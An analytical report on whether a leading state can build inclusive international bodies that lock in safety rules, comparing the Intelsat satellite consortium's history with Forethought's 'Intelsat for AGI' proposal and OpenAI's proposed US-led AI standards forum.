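# Can a technological leader build inclusive international bodies that lock in safety norms? The satellite consortia and frontier AI

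## What the satellite consortia were and what question they raise

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a consortium of states that jointly owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and a small group of mostly allied countries founded it in 1964, when only the United States had launched communications satellites. Members put in capital, paid for the circuits they used and took a return on their investment. A private US company, the Communications Satellite Corporation or Comsat, represented the United States, held most of the votes at first and managed the system. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Soviet Union also joined a later body, Inmarsat, which provided satellite communications for ships.

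The history of these organisations raises the question of whether a state that leads the world in a technology can build a body that many other states join, and write safety rules there that last. Governments now face a version of this question with frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, that is, AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Much of its case rests on the United States having committed itself to a shared satellite system before consulting any partner, when it could have built one alone. But the paper is about how states might build AI together, and it leaves open how such a project would make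 its members keep their commitments, which is the hard part for safety rules.

### What a communications satellite does

A communications satellite relays messages between ground stations. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes how a message travels over ordinary lines to a ground station, up to the satellite, down to a ground station abroad and into the telephone network there. A ground station, or earth station, is the set of antennas and equipment that exchanges signals with the satellite and connects to the lines on land. A country without access to one cannot use the satellite. So even a state with all the rockets and satellites needed other governments to build earth stations, or to let someone else build them, before it could sell an international service.

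The cost of an earth station depends on the satellite's orbit. A satellite in a low or medium orbit moves across the sky, so the antenna has to follow it and switch to the next one as it sets, and the system needs a fleet. A geostationary satellite, about 22,300 miles (35,800 kilometres) above the equator, circles the Earth in exactly one day. It therefore stays above the same spot, and the antenna can stay pointed at it. Three evenly spaced geostationary satellites can reach almost the whole planet, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Spin Doctors* explains. Getting one into that orbit was difficult. Joseph Pelton, a former Intelsat official, writes in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025) that Hughes Aircraft's first attempt, Syncom 1, failed in February 1963, and that Syncom 2 relayed a single voice channel across the Atlantic that summer.

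Accounts differ on why Comsat chose geostationary satellites. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, a short history for NASA, mentions cost among several reasons. Grosselin, in an article on satellites and US strategy, credits developing countries, which wanted cheap antennas. But Comsat had ordered its first satellite before any country signed the 1964 agreements, so pressure from members cannot explain that order. Forethought's explanation fits the dates better: the US government wanted coverage of the developing world, and the Defense Department wanted simple, portable ground stations.

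### Why governments cared

The first reason was telephone traffic. The first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, carried 36 calls at a time and cost 30 to 50 million dollars. John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, estimated that one satellite might carry a thousand, and wondered whether it would be worth a billion dollars. Forecasters in the early 1960s expected demand for international circuits to exceed the capacity of cable and radio, some soon after 1965 and others not until 1975. Comsat's Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, had 240 voice channels when it launched, while all the transatlantic telephone cables together had 317 circuits by Grosselin's count.

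Prestige mattered at least as much to the White House. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957 and the first man, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. Eight days later President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a space programme "in which we could win". The Soviet Union had larger rockets, but the United States had smaller and better electronics, which a useful satellite depends on heavily. On 24 April the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote to Johnson that communications satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR". Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's advisory National Aeronautics and Space Council, quoted the memorandum in Safely's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984). In a speech that May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing and to provide 50 million dollars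 to speed up communications satellites.

The United States also had reasons to include countries just leaving colonial rule. Long-distance lines across much of the developing world were unreliable or missing, and where they worked, Western European powers controlled them. A company looking for profit would have linked only North America and Western Europe, which Soviet propaganda could have exploited. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the Vice President*, asked Johnson's Space Council for a policy that gave particular attention to "newly developing nations throughout the world". According to Forethought, the US government wanted to keep these countries from turning communist, spread American culture and draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. Wide coverage therefore helped the United States in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so the offer to share was at least partly self-interested.

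### The choice of 1961 and 1962

AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls that began in the United States, moved first. In 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a worldwide satellite system and asked for permission to launch an experimental satellite. According to Whalen, the government was surprised and had no policy for responding. The Eisenhower administration had tended to treat satellites as part of the existing private telephone business. Its last budget relied on a private investment of ten million dollars for communications satellite research, and Welsh assumed that the money would come from AT&T.

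The Eisenhower administration refused to make AT&T its chosen partner. James Webb, Kennedy's head of NASA, told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce in July 1961 that the outgoing administration had declined an offer from the company and called for competing bids instead. He thought it did so because one company should not be "completely in control of this whole vast operation", according to the record of the hearings, *Communications Satellites* (1962). Kennedy's officials went further. They put public money into the research and, according to Slotten's *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, overturned the earlier policy.

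Nearly everyone involved assumed that only one commercial system would exist for years to come, because satellites cost so much and usable radio frequencies were scarce. Its owner would have no competitor in space, and government agencies disagreed about who that should be. The FCC saw satellites as a supplement to cable and radio, and in May 1961 it leaned towards a joint venture open only to the existing international telephone and telegraph companies. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that a public body would require a new law and cause delay. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and because it thought this would look better abroad.

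Forethought puts the Justice Department in the public-ownership camp too, but the department endorsed no plan in its May 1961 statement to the FCC. It objected to ownership or control "by a single private organization", however strictly regulated, and asked that every interested carrier and equipment maker have the chance to buy a share. The department was worried about AT&T, and a broadly owned private company could address that worry as well as a public one.

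*An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) compares three bills that reached Congress in early 1962. Senator Robert Kerr's, in January, would have given the satellite system to the telephone and telegraph companies. Senator Estes Kefauver's, at the end of February, would have made it government property, on the ground that taxpayers had already paid for much of the research. The administration's bill, introduced between those two, took a middle position by proposing a private company with shares on sale to the public. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) called the system "a government-created monopoly" and argued that the government could not in good conscience reserve it for a few existing firms. Welsh, who drafted the administration's bill, was sure that Congress would have rejected a government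 corporation. Supporters of public ownership filibustered in the Senate but lost. The bill passed the Senate by 66 votes to 11 and the House by 354 to 9, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) authorised Comsat, a corporation "for profit" that would not be a government agency. Kennedy's draft had offered the telephone and telegraph companies only non-voting stock. Congress let them hold up to half of the voting shares and elect six of the fifteen directors, though no single carrier could vote for more than three candidates. The other shareholders elected six more, and the president appointed three. The president also supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments, which made a profit-making firm an instrument of U.S. foreign policy.

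In the Act's declaration of policy, Congress called for a system built "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" that would serve poorer countries as well as rich ones. It also asked for fair access for all authorised users, lower charges and competition among suppliers. It set no rule meant to prevent harm. It told the president to ensure that foreign countries could take part in good time, but did not otherwise settle what form the cooperation would take. It also left room for additional American systems if the national interest required them. The commitment to a single global commercial system, rather than several competing ones, came from the executive branch, which listed it among the basic US objectives in a position paper of February 1964. The State Department later published the paper in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

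### From the 1962 Act to privatisation

The American negotiators wanted a quick agreement and got one by leaving the harder questions for later. The 1964 agreements, known as the interim arrangements, came with a promise to renegotiate. The definitive arrangements that replaced them entered into force almost four years after the first conference, held in 1969.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act, which provides for Comsat |
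| August 1964 | The first members sign the interim arrangements and so found Intelsat |
| April 1965 | Comsat launches Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite |
| July 1969 | Intelsat completes global coverage, days before the first Moon landing |
| 1971 | The Soviet Union and its allies found Intersputnik; Intelsat's definitive arrangements open for signature |
| February 1973 | The definitive arrangements take effect |
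| 1979 | Inmarsat begins as an international organisation for maritime satellite communications |
| 1999 | Inmarsat becomes a private company |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |

Nineteen countries had signed the interim arrangements by the end of 1964. President Johnson's *Statement by the President Giving Highlights of His Report on Communications Satellites* lists the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel, and fourteen countries in Western Europe, including Vatican City. Despite the talk of newly developing nations, none were in Africa or Latin America, and none belonged to the Soviet bloc. By 1983 there were 109 members, according to Shifflet.

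### Terms and tests

In this report, a technological leader is a state whose firms or agencies can do what others cannot yet do, and which could go ahead alone. The United States was one in 1964. According to the State Department's position paper of that February, no other country had launched a communications satellite, the Europeans were at least several years from doing so with their own rockets, and the Soviet Union probably had the technology but had not used it. Comsat also raised money easily. Its first share sale brought in 200 million dollars, and buyers wanted more shares than it had to sell.

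An inclusive body is an international organisation open to states of different blocs and levels of wealth, whatever their voting weight. An organisation may therefore be inclusive even if one member can outvote all the others. Whether the others will accept this is a separate question.

A safety norm is a rule or standard meant to prevent harm, as distinct from a rule about price, access or market share. Intelsat's rules were mostly of the latter kind, covering who could join and use the satellites, what members paid and earned, who could bid for contracts, who could see the technical information, and whether members could set up competing systems. Members did have to build earth stations that worked with Intelsat's satellites, but they had their own reason to comply, since a country with an incompatible station had no service. Safety rules seldom carry such an immediate incentive. An AI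 developer that skips a costly test loses nothing at once and may get ahead of a developer that runs it. Good compliance with Intelsat's technical standards is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with safety standards for AI.

Locking in a rule means making it last after the state that set it has lost the power or the will to enforce it. Other states may overtake the leader, or the leader may stay ahead and decide that the rule no longer suits it.

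These definitions lead to four tests that apply to both satellite consortia and proposed AI bodies. How broad was the membership, across allies, rival blocs and poor states? Who controlled the decisions, on paper and in practice? Did rivals join, stay out, or build a rival body, meaning one that does similar work on other terms? And what lasted once the leader's advantage had shrunk? For Intelsat, the fourth test can only cover commercial rules. Inmarsat is a better case for studying lasting safety rules, because ships use its satellites to call for help.

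## The case that a leader can do it by sharing control

The best-known argument that a powerful state can write rules that outlast its power comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. *After Victory* (2001) examines the choices of states that have just won a major war and are far stronger than the rest. They can dominate the others, withdraw, or use their temporary advantage to build an order that the others will accept. From the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, Ikenberry argues that building an order often serves the winner best, provided that it accepts real limits on its own power. A state that leads in one technology could in principle make a similar deal, and several proposals for AI assume that it can.

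### Ikenberry's bargain

The argument is that the winner's power is at its peak and will probably decline. If it rules by force, it has to compel compliance every time, weaker states have a reason to combine against it, and they will drop its rules as soon as they can. So the winner has a reason to take less in the early years than it could, and to bind itself to institutions in which the others have a say. In return, the weaker states accept rules that broadly suit the winner and agree to keep following them later, when they might get better terms by refusing.

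The weaker states gain most at the beginning. A country that depends on a much stronger one may fear both being pushed around and being abandoned. After 1945, many Western European governments worried at least as much that the Americans would leave as that they would dominate. NATO tied the United States to the defence of Europe and gave European governments a regular hearing. In return, those governments gave up the chance to recover first and bargain afterwards.

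A promise of restraint from a state that can break it is not worth much by itself, so the argument has to explain why other states would believe it. Part of Ikenberry's answer is that in an open democracy, foreign governments can watch decisions taking shape, lobby the people who make them and notice early when policy is turning. He therefore thinks democracies can strike this bargain more convincingly than other states, and that this helps explain why the settlement of 1945 went so much further than that of 1815.

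Ikenberry also argues that institutions last because officials build routines around them and firms invest on the assumption that they will stay. A replacement has to be better by enough to justify switching, so an institution can outlast the balance of power that produced it. He points to NATO and the Western economic institutions, which continued after the Soviet collapse removed the threat that many scholars thought was holding them together.

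That is good evidence that such rules can last, but weaker evidence that they can include rivals. Soviet delegates attended the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but the Soviet Union joined neither. For decades the order that lasted was among countries on one side of the Cold War. The United States in 1945 also led in nearly everything, including money and military force, whereas a state that leads in only one technology has less to offer other countries and less to withhold from them.

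The 1964 satellite agreements partly resemble Ikenberry's bargain, since the United States could have gone ahead alone but agreed to share technical information and let some important decisions depend on allied votes. The timing was different, however. Ikenberry's leader gives up gains early to keep influence later. According to Forethought, the American negotiators kept as much control as they could early, tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible, and in return made promises about what would come after it, because every party expected the American lead to shrink. They did secure some principles for the future. The interim agreements required any successor to keep a single global system, protect members' investments, and stay open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, through which governments coordinate telecommunications. So the United States tried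 to fix Intelsat's purpose in advance and accepted that its own control would lapse.

### Starting with a committed few

A leader that decides to share control still has to decide with whom, and when. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom use a formal model to argue that the order in which states join affects how demanding an international organisation's rules become. If the states that want the most cooperation found the organisation, and then admit others in order of their willingness to cooperate, the rules should end up more demanding than if all the states had founded it together. Admitting members in this order can therefore soften the trade-off people often assume between having many members and having demanding rules, in which each reluctant member weakens the common rule.

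A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose nine states each want a safety rule of a different strictness, from 1 to 9, and they change the rule one step at a time, with a two-thirds vote needed for each step. If all nine start together with no rule, they stop at 4, because only five of them want to go on to 5. Now suppose only the three strictest states found the body. They settle on 8. The others then join one at a time, strictest first, and the rule falls to 7 and finally to 6, where it stays because only five of the nine want it lower. The rule ends up stricter in the second case because the two-thirds requirement protects whatever is already in place, and the strict states had set a strict rule before the others joined.

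The example assumes that a state that wants a strictness of 1 would rather join a body at 7 than stay outside. That is plausible when members get something outsiders don't, such as lower tariffs or a satellite circuit. Britain stayed out of the European Economic Community when six countries founded it in the 1950s, then found exclusion damaging enough that it accepted most of the existing rules and joined in 1973. Attracting members to a safety body is harder, because outsiders benefit from other countries' caution without being careful themselves. A small group of careful states would need to offer the rest something else, and for AI the usual suggestion is access to the technology.

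The United States did start Intelsat with a small group, but for different reasons. Forethought reports that within a month of the Communications Satellite Act, the government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay and expected poorer countries to insist on one vote per country. It went to the Europeans because it expected the most opposition from them, since they wanted to protect their empires' cable and radio networks. Intelsat's founders included the states best placed to obstruct the system, so its growth to more than a hundred members is poor evidence that a keen minority can bring others up to its own standard.

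### What Forethought takes from Intelsat

The first lesson in Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, is that several governments can jointly build a technology that matters both commercially and strategically, because some already have. In their account, the United States shared the satellite system because it was strategically important, and its propaganda value came from sharing it. Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade.

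MacAskill and Hadshar themselves qualify the strategic half of this claim. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for classified traffic, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Intelsat's members shared the commercial technology and left out the most sensitive parts. Governments would find that separation harder with AGI, since the same system could run a company's accounts or plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this makes a joint project more difficult, and suggest giving full technical access only to a small inner group, perhaps limited to the "Five Eyes", the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But they also see a drawback to a narrow membership, since including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

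They also argue that the United States did better by sharing than it would have alone. It needed other countries' consent for earth stations, and it needed radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Imposing a system would also have undermined its propaganda value. The allies got access to the technology and a say in running it. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but gave up because their technology was not good enough.

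The United States would need more from its allies for AI than it did for satellites. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply, and many leading researchers are not American. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a joint project more attractive to both sides, although allies with more bargaining power may also hold out longer.

They would most like to repeat the speed with which Intelsat was set up. The interim agreements were signed only two years after the 1962 Act, although the US government had thought little beforehand about what an international arrangement would look like. It was in a hurry because of the space race, and because it wanted satellites in service before a large expansion of undersea cables, planned for 1966, could take away their customers. It even pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred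 satellites to new cables where either would do. The talks involved few countries, and became simpler still when the Europeans chose to bargain as a bloc. In response, the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

Postponing the hardest questions also saved time, and the American negotiators were willing to give up later influence in exchange. MacAskill and Hadshar add that if American dominance in AI grew, Washington might be less willing to make that trade.

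MacAskill and Hadshar's last lesson is that founding a joint project gives governments a chance to steer the technology. AT&T's medium-orbit satellites were further along and would probably have produced a working international system sooner, though mainly for rich countries. Under Intelsat, the US government got the geostationary system it wanted. MacAskill and Hadshar think an AI project could likewise favour safe and useful applications through funding, guaranteed markets and bans on unsafe uses. The satellite case supports only part of this. Comsat had placed its first order before Intelsat existed, so the United States chose the direction through a national company and the international body inherited it. The members also did not have to give up a dangerous version of the technology, as they would under a ban on unsafe AI.

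### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He wants a single project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. He prefers this to an American government project, which would place fewer limits on American power, and to a UN project, which he thinks would be less feasible, though more legitimate and more likely to include China.

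The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. Other governments, including China, could buy in as non-founding members if they agreed to the rules. The shares would be as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
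|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Other governments, and companies and individuals without votes, who could buy in stages | 23% |

Votes would follow equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), MacAskill proposes requiring a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

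The central safety rule is that members would stop training frontier models outside the project. In the draft treaty, this becomes a licensing system. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and the training would be supervised to check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved.

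Countries that did not join could still be in good standing if they verifiably refrained from such training and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that were neither members nor in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. It is doubtful that access would secure compliance, and the question needs separate treatment, but the offer answers the difficulty raised by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom because it gives a reluctant state something to lose by staying out.

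MacAskill's most original provisions are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Ikenberry relies on open politics and treaties to make a leader's restraint believable, whereas MacAskill would partly rely on hardware and cryptography. If these measures worked, they would be a stronger guarantee than any that Intelsat's members had. But half of the computing capacity would still be in the United States, and an ally's switch would be useless if the host country could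 block its signal.

Like the 1964 agreements, the treaty would be interim. Members would have to settle definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This copies Intelsat's method but perhaps not the condition that made it work. In 1964 everyone expected the Europeans' bargaining position to improve with time, so a promise to renegotiate was worth having. Under this treaty, the renegotiation could come several years after AGI, the event most likely to decide who holds power. By then the allies' best protection would be the votes, switches and keys they had obtained at the start.

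One of MacAskill's aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and he does not try to write permanent safety rules. The draft treaty settles who decides but leaves most of the content to later votes, including the values that developers build into the system and a policy that ties precautions to capabilities. This design provides a procedure and gives the allies a blocking vote on major questions, but it does not guarantee that a particular safety standard would survive if the US government changed its mind.

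He describes the text as work in progress, from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He only tentatively favours an international project at all. He worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that it would make slow or poor decisions, and that it might concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would. He calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and defends it only because it may be the one feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

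He is also unsure how the United States would be brought to agree. Allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or bar their citizens from American AI projects, but he calls many such demands "far outside the current realm of likelihood". Such demands become more plausible if leaders believe that AI is about to start improving itself very quickly, but he thought American leaders were more likely to see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet.

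### OpenAI's proposals for a US-led standards body

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a lighter arrangement. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026 he called for "a US-led international forum" of government representatives and independent technical experts. It would establish accepted standards, give impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman thought the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race. In a passage of his article that Reece (2026) reproduces, Altman argued that citizens and the people they elect should make the rules, not the companies that build AI.

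Two weeks later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), set out a route to such a forum in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. American states would pass similar safety laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would take that standard abroad. In this simple form of the leader's strategy, the leading country writes the rules at home and other countries then adopt them.

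OpenAI has been less clear about who the others are. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane said in May that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, and that America's lead in AI was an opportunity to create one. In his July essay, he writes of a "US-led democratic AI stack" and of getting advanced tools to allies and trusted partners. A forum could be inclusive if it supplied anyone who follows the rules, but not if it supplied only friends, however good its rules were.

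The company became more specific about the standards in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, keeping humans in control and deciding when development should slow or stop. He added that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead internationally. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for an American-led effort whose main parts are a mechanism for developing compatible national and international standards, and common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, and the AI safety institutes of other countries, including India and Kenya as well as close American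 allies.

The standards would cover how much of a company's AI research is automated, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify the severity of incidents. According to the proposal, as quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law, so they would bind nobody until a government adopted them, and a later government could drop them. Altman and his colleagues returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

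OpenAI has a stake in this proposal. The forum would govern OpenAI, among other companies, and make its products available, and OpenAI would find a standard less burdensome than a licence. These interests are a reason to look closely at what would happen to a company that ignored the rules, though they do not make the proposal wrong. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, urged the G7 governments to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, prefers rules closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

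MacAskill and Altman both want the United States to lead, but through different kinds of organisation. MacAskill's project would build AI and own the models, so it could decide how to train them, when to pause and whom to supply, much as Intelsat chose its satellites and set the technical terms for earth stations. But it would need an enormous budget and a much stricter version of Intelsat's rule against competing systems, and it would concentrate a great deal of power in one place.

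A standards body would build nothing, so it would cost far less, and it could admit countries that will never own a share of a frontier model. But companies would keep competing, and the body would have to persuade governments to adopt its standards and then check whether companies were following them. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE points out, but companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Altman's July forum falls between the two designs. It would promise access to a technology it did not make, so it would depend on the companies, or on American export controls, to deny access to a country that broke the rules.

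Intelsat is therefore a closer precedent for MacAskill's project than for anything OpenAI has proposed. Altman's examples are aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were both building up their nuclear arsenals.

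## The case that a leader's rules last only as long as its lead

MacAskill and Altman both want the United States to use its lead in AI to shape rules that other countries will follow. Many political scientists would expect those rules to weaken as the lead shrinks. In their view, the terms of an international body mostly reflect the members' relative strength at its founding, and members rewrite the terms or leave once that balance changes. Ikenberry accepts that power shifts, but thinks good institutions can hold off the consequences for decades.

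### Krasner on global communications

The political scientist Stephen Krasner based his argument in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991) on the history of communications. An arrangement is on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics, if nobody could do better under another one without somebody else doing worse. Many arrangements can meet this test, and states may care a great deal about which one they get.

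Krasner thought that in communications, states could usually see that they needed a common arrangement but disagreed about which one, and the stronger states tended to get their way. He was criticising scholars who explained international bodies as remedies for market failure. On their account, states are stuck with an outcome they all dislike, as in an arms race that each would stop if it could trust the others. A body that gathers information and monitors promises can then make everyone better off, so the main task is to design it well.

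Suppose two countries want to link their telephone networks, but their manufacturers make equipment to different standards. Both countries would be better off linking under either standard than not linking, but each prefers its own. Krasner describes three ways a strong state can get the outcome it prefers. It can decide who takes part, move first so that the others have to adapt, or change what the options are worth. The United States used all three with satellites. It kept developing countries out of the first talks, let Comsat order a satellite before any country had signed, and discouraged new cables.

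Krasner also compared kinds of communication. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. No common rules emerged, and the stronger states did as they liked. A state can broadcast across a border or photograph a country from orbit without that country's help. No state could arrange telephone service or allocate radio frequencies alone, so governments agreed on rules for both. Intelsat belongs with the telephone cases, because the United States had the satellites but needed foreign earth stations.

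Frontier AI is harder to classify. A state with enough chips can train a model without foreign permission, which makes AI look more like remote sensing. But the chips depend on foreign suppliers, and a leader may also want rivals to hold back their own dangerous systems. Krasner's comparison suggests that common rules are more likely the more a leader needs from others.

He thought institutions were useful because all the states with a coordination problem would have been worse off without them. But he found that earlier agreements did little to restrain states that had gained power from new technology. Such states reopened the rules, for example on radio frequencies from the 1970s and on telecommunications from the 1980s.

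A recent review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), makes a similar complaint about writing on AI. It objects that a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas often asks what "we" should do about AI, when states, international institutions and technology companies have different aims and different kinds of power. But AI safety does have something of the market failure that Krasner played down, since every government might be better off without a race. A limit on training could prevent that race and still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect. Governments would need monitoring to make the limit work, and they would still have to bargain over where to set it.

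### What each side could get alone

An example with invented numbers shows why the terms of a bargain should follow power. A leader and a partner can earn 100 by running a joint system. Alone, the leader could earn 45 and the partner 5, so neither will accept less. Agreeing therefore earns them an extra 50 in total. If they split that equally, the leader gets 70 and the partner 30.

Some years later, the partner has built its own rockets and satellites and could earn 40 alone. The amount the leader could earn alone has not changed, and neither has the total they could earn together, so an agreement now adds only 15.

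| | When the partner is weak | When the partner has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Leader could earn alone | 45 | 45 |
| Partner could earn alone | 5 | 40 |
| Extra gain from agreeing | 50 | 15 |
| Leader's share of the joint system | 70 | 52.5 |
| Partner's share of the joint system | 30 | 47.5 |

The partner's alternative has improved by 35, so its share rises by half of that. The leader gives up 17.5 even though it is no worse at building satellites. If the leader insisted on the old terms, the partner would do better to leave, because its alternative is worth 40 and the old terms give it only 30. The leader would then be left with 45, less than the 52.5 it would keep by renegotiating.

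The terms should therefore favour the leader most at the start and loosen as others catch up. Cooperation also becomes more fragile. When the gain from agreement was 50, cooperation could survive a serious quarrel. With a gain of only 15, the joint system would stop being worthwhile if the value of the leader's own alternative rose from 45 to above 60.

The equal split is an assumption, and another reasonable assumption gives a different pattern. Some bargaining theorists hold that an alternative matters only if it is better than the current deal, because otherwise the threat to leave is not credible. A partner receiving 30 would then gain nothing if its alternative improved from 5 to 25. If the alternative reached 40, the partner could demand 40 but no more. On this assumption, a leader's terms can look stable for years and then change suddenly.

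### Joining because the old arrangement has gone

In the example, the partner gains by joining because it gets 30 instead of 5. But suppose it had been earning 35 from its undersea cables before the leader launched any satellites. The satellites then take most of the partner's customers, and what it can earn without joining falls to 5. It still signs willingly, but it is worse off than before the leader acted.

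Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls the leader's advantage "go-it-alone power". A state has this power if it would benefit from a new arrangement even without the others. When it goes ahead, the old state of affairs is no longer available, and the others must choose between joining and being left out. Gruber applies the idea to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States had already made a trade agreement that put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage, so Mexico could no longer choose its earlier position.

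Gruber's account also explains why dissatisfied members stay. They know the arrangement would carry on without them, so by leaving they would only lose its benefits. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Richard Rosecrance praises this as a new insight into why states join bodies they might be expected to resist, but he is not persuaded by Gruber's explanation of why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

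The European governments of 1964 partly fit the description, since they had cable business to lose and no rival system to turn to. But satellites also gave them more circuits and a return on their investment, so it is not clear that they lost overall. Countries with poor overseas lines had less to lose.

If Gruber is right, a large membership is weak evidence that the members like the rules. Some may have joined because the leader left them no better option, and they would have the least reason to keep the rules once they had an alternative. An AI safety body that recruited members by threatening to cut them off from the best models could have this weakness from the start.

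### Rivals and the pressure to adjust

Shifts in power change the terms of some international organisations faster than others. Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) attributes the difference to competition, comparing international bodies to firms. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, they can credibly threaten to leave, and the body must adjust or lose them. If they have nowhere else to go, the body can keep terms that many of them resent.

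Japan's campaign for more influence at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the 1980s offers a good comparison, because it made similar demands of two organisations with a common origin. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in voting power at the Fund, as Lipscy pointed out in an interview with the Stanford News Service. Japanese officials threatened to withhold money from both organisations, and got what they wanted much sooner at the World Bank. Development aid has many possible providers, including single governments and private donors. Stopping a financial crisis takes a great deal of money at short notice, sensitive information about many countries, and enough political cover to impose unpopular conditions, and a new body would struggle to supply all of these. Lipscy's earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), uses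 the features the two organisations share to test whether competition accounts for the difference.

The strongest evidence that rules can outlast the power behind them comes from bodies with little competition. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the main Allied powers of the Second World War. In 2010, Lipscy notes, Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, against 3.2 percent for China and 1.6 percent for Russia, but neither Japan nor Germany had a permanent seat. So rules do not always change when power does. But the rules that lasted here are privileges that their holders want to keep, and a safety norm that restrains its own authors would not have the same defenders.

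Threatening to leave does not always work either. The United States paid the largest share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, but had one vote, like every other member. In 1984 it demanded more say, and it left when the other members refused. UNESCO did not seriously reform until 1999.

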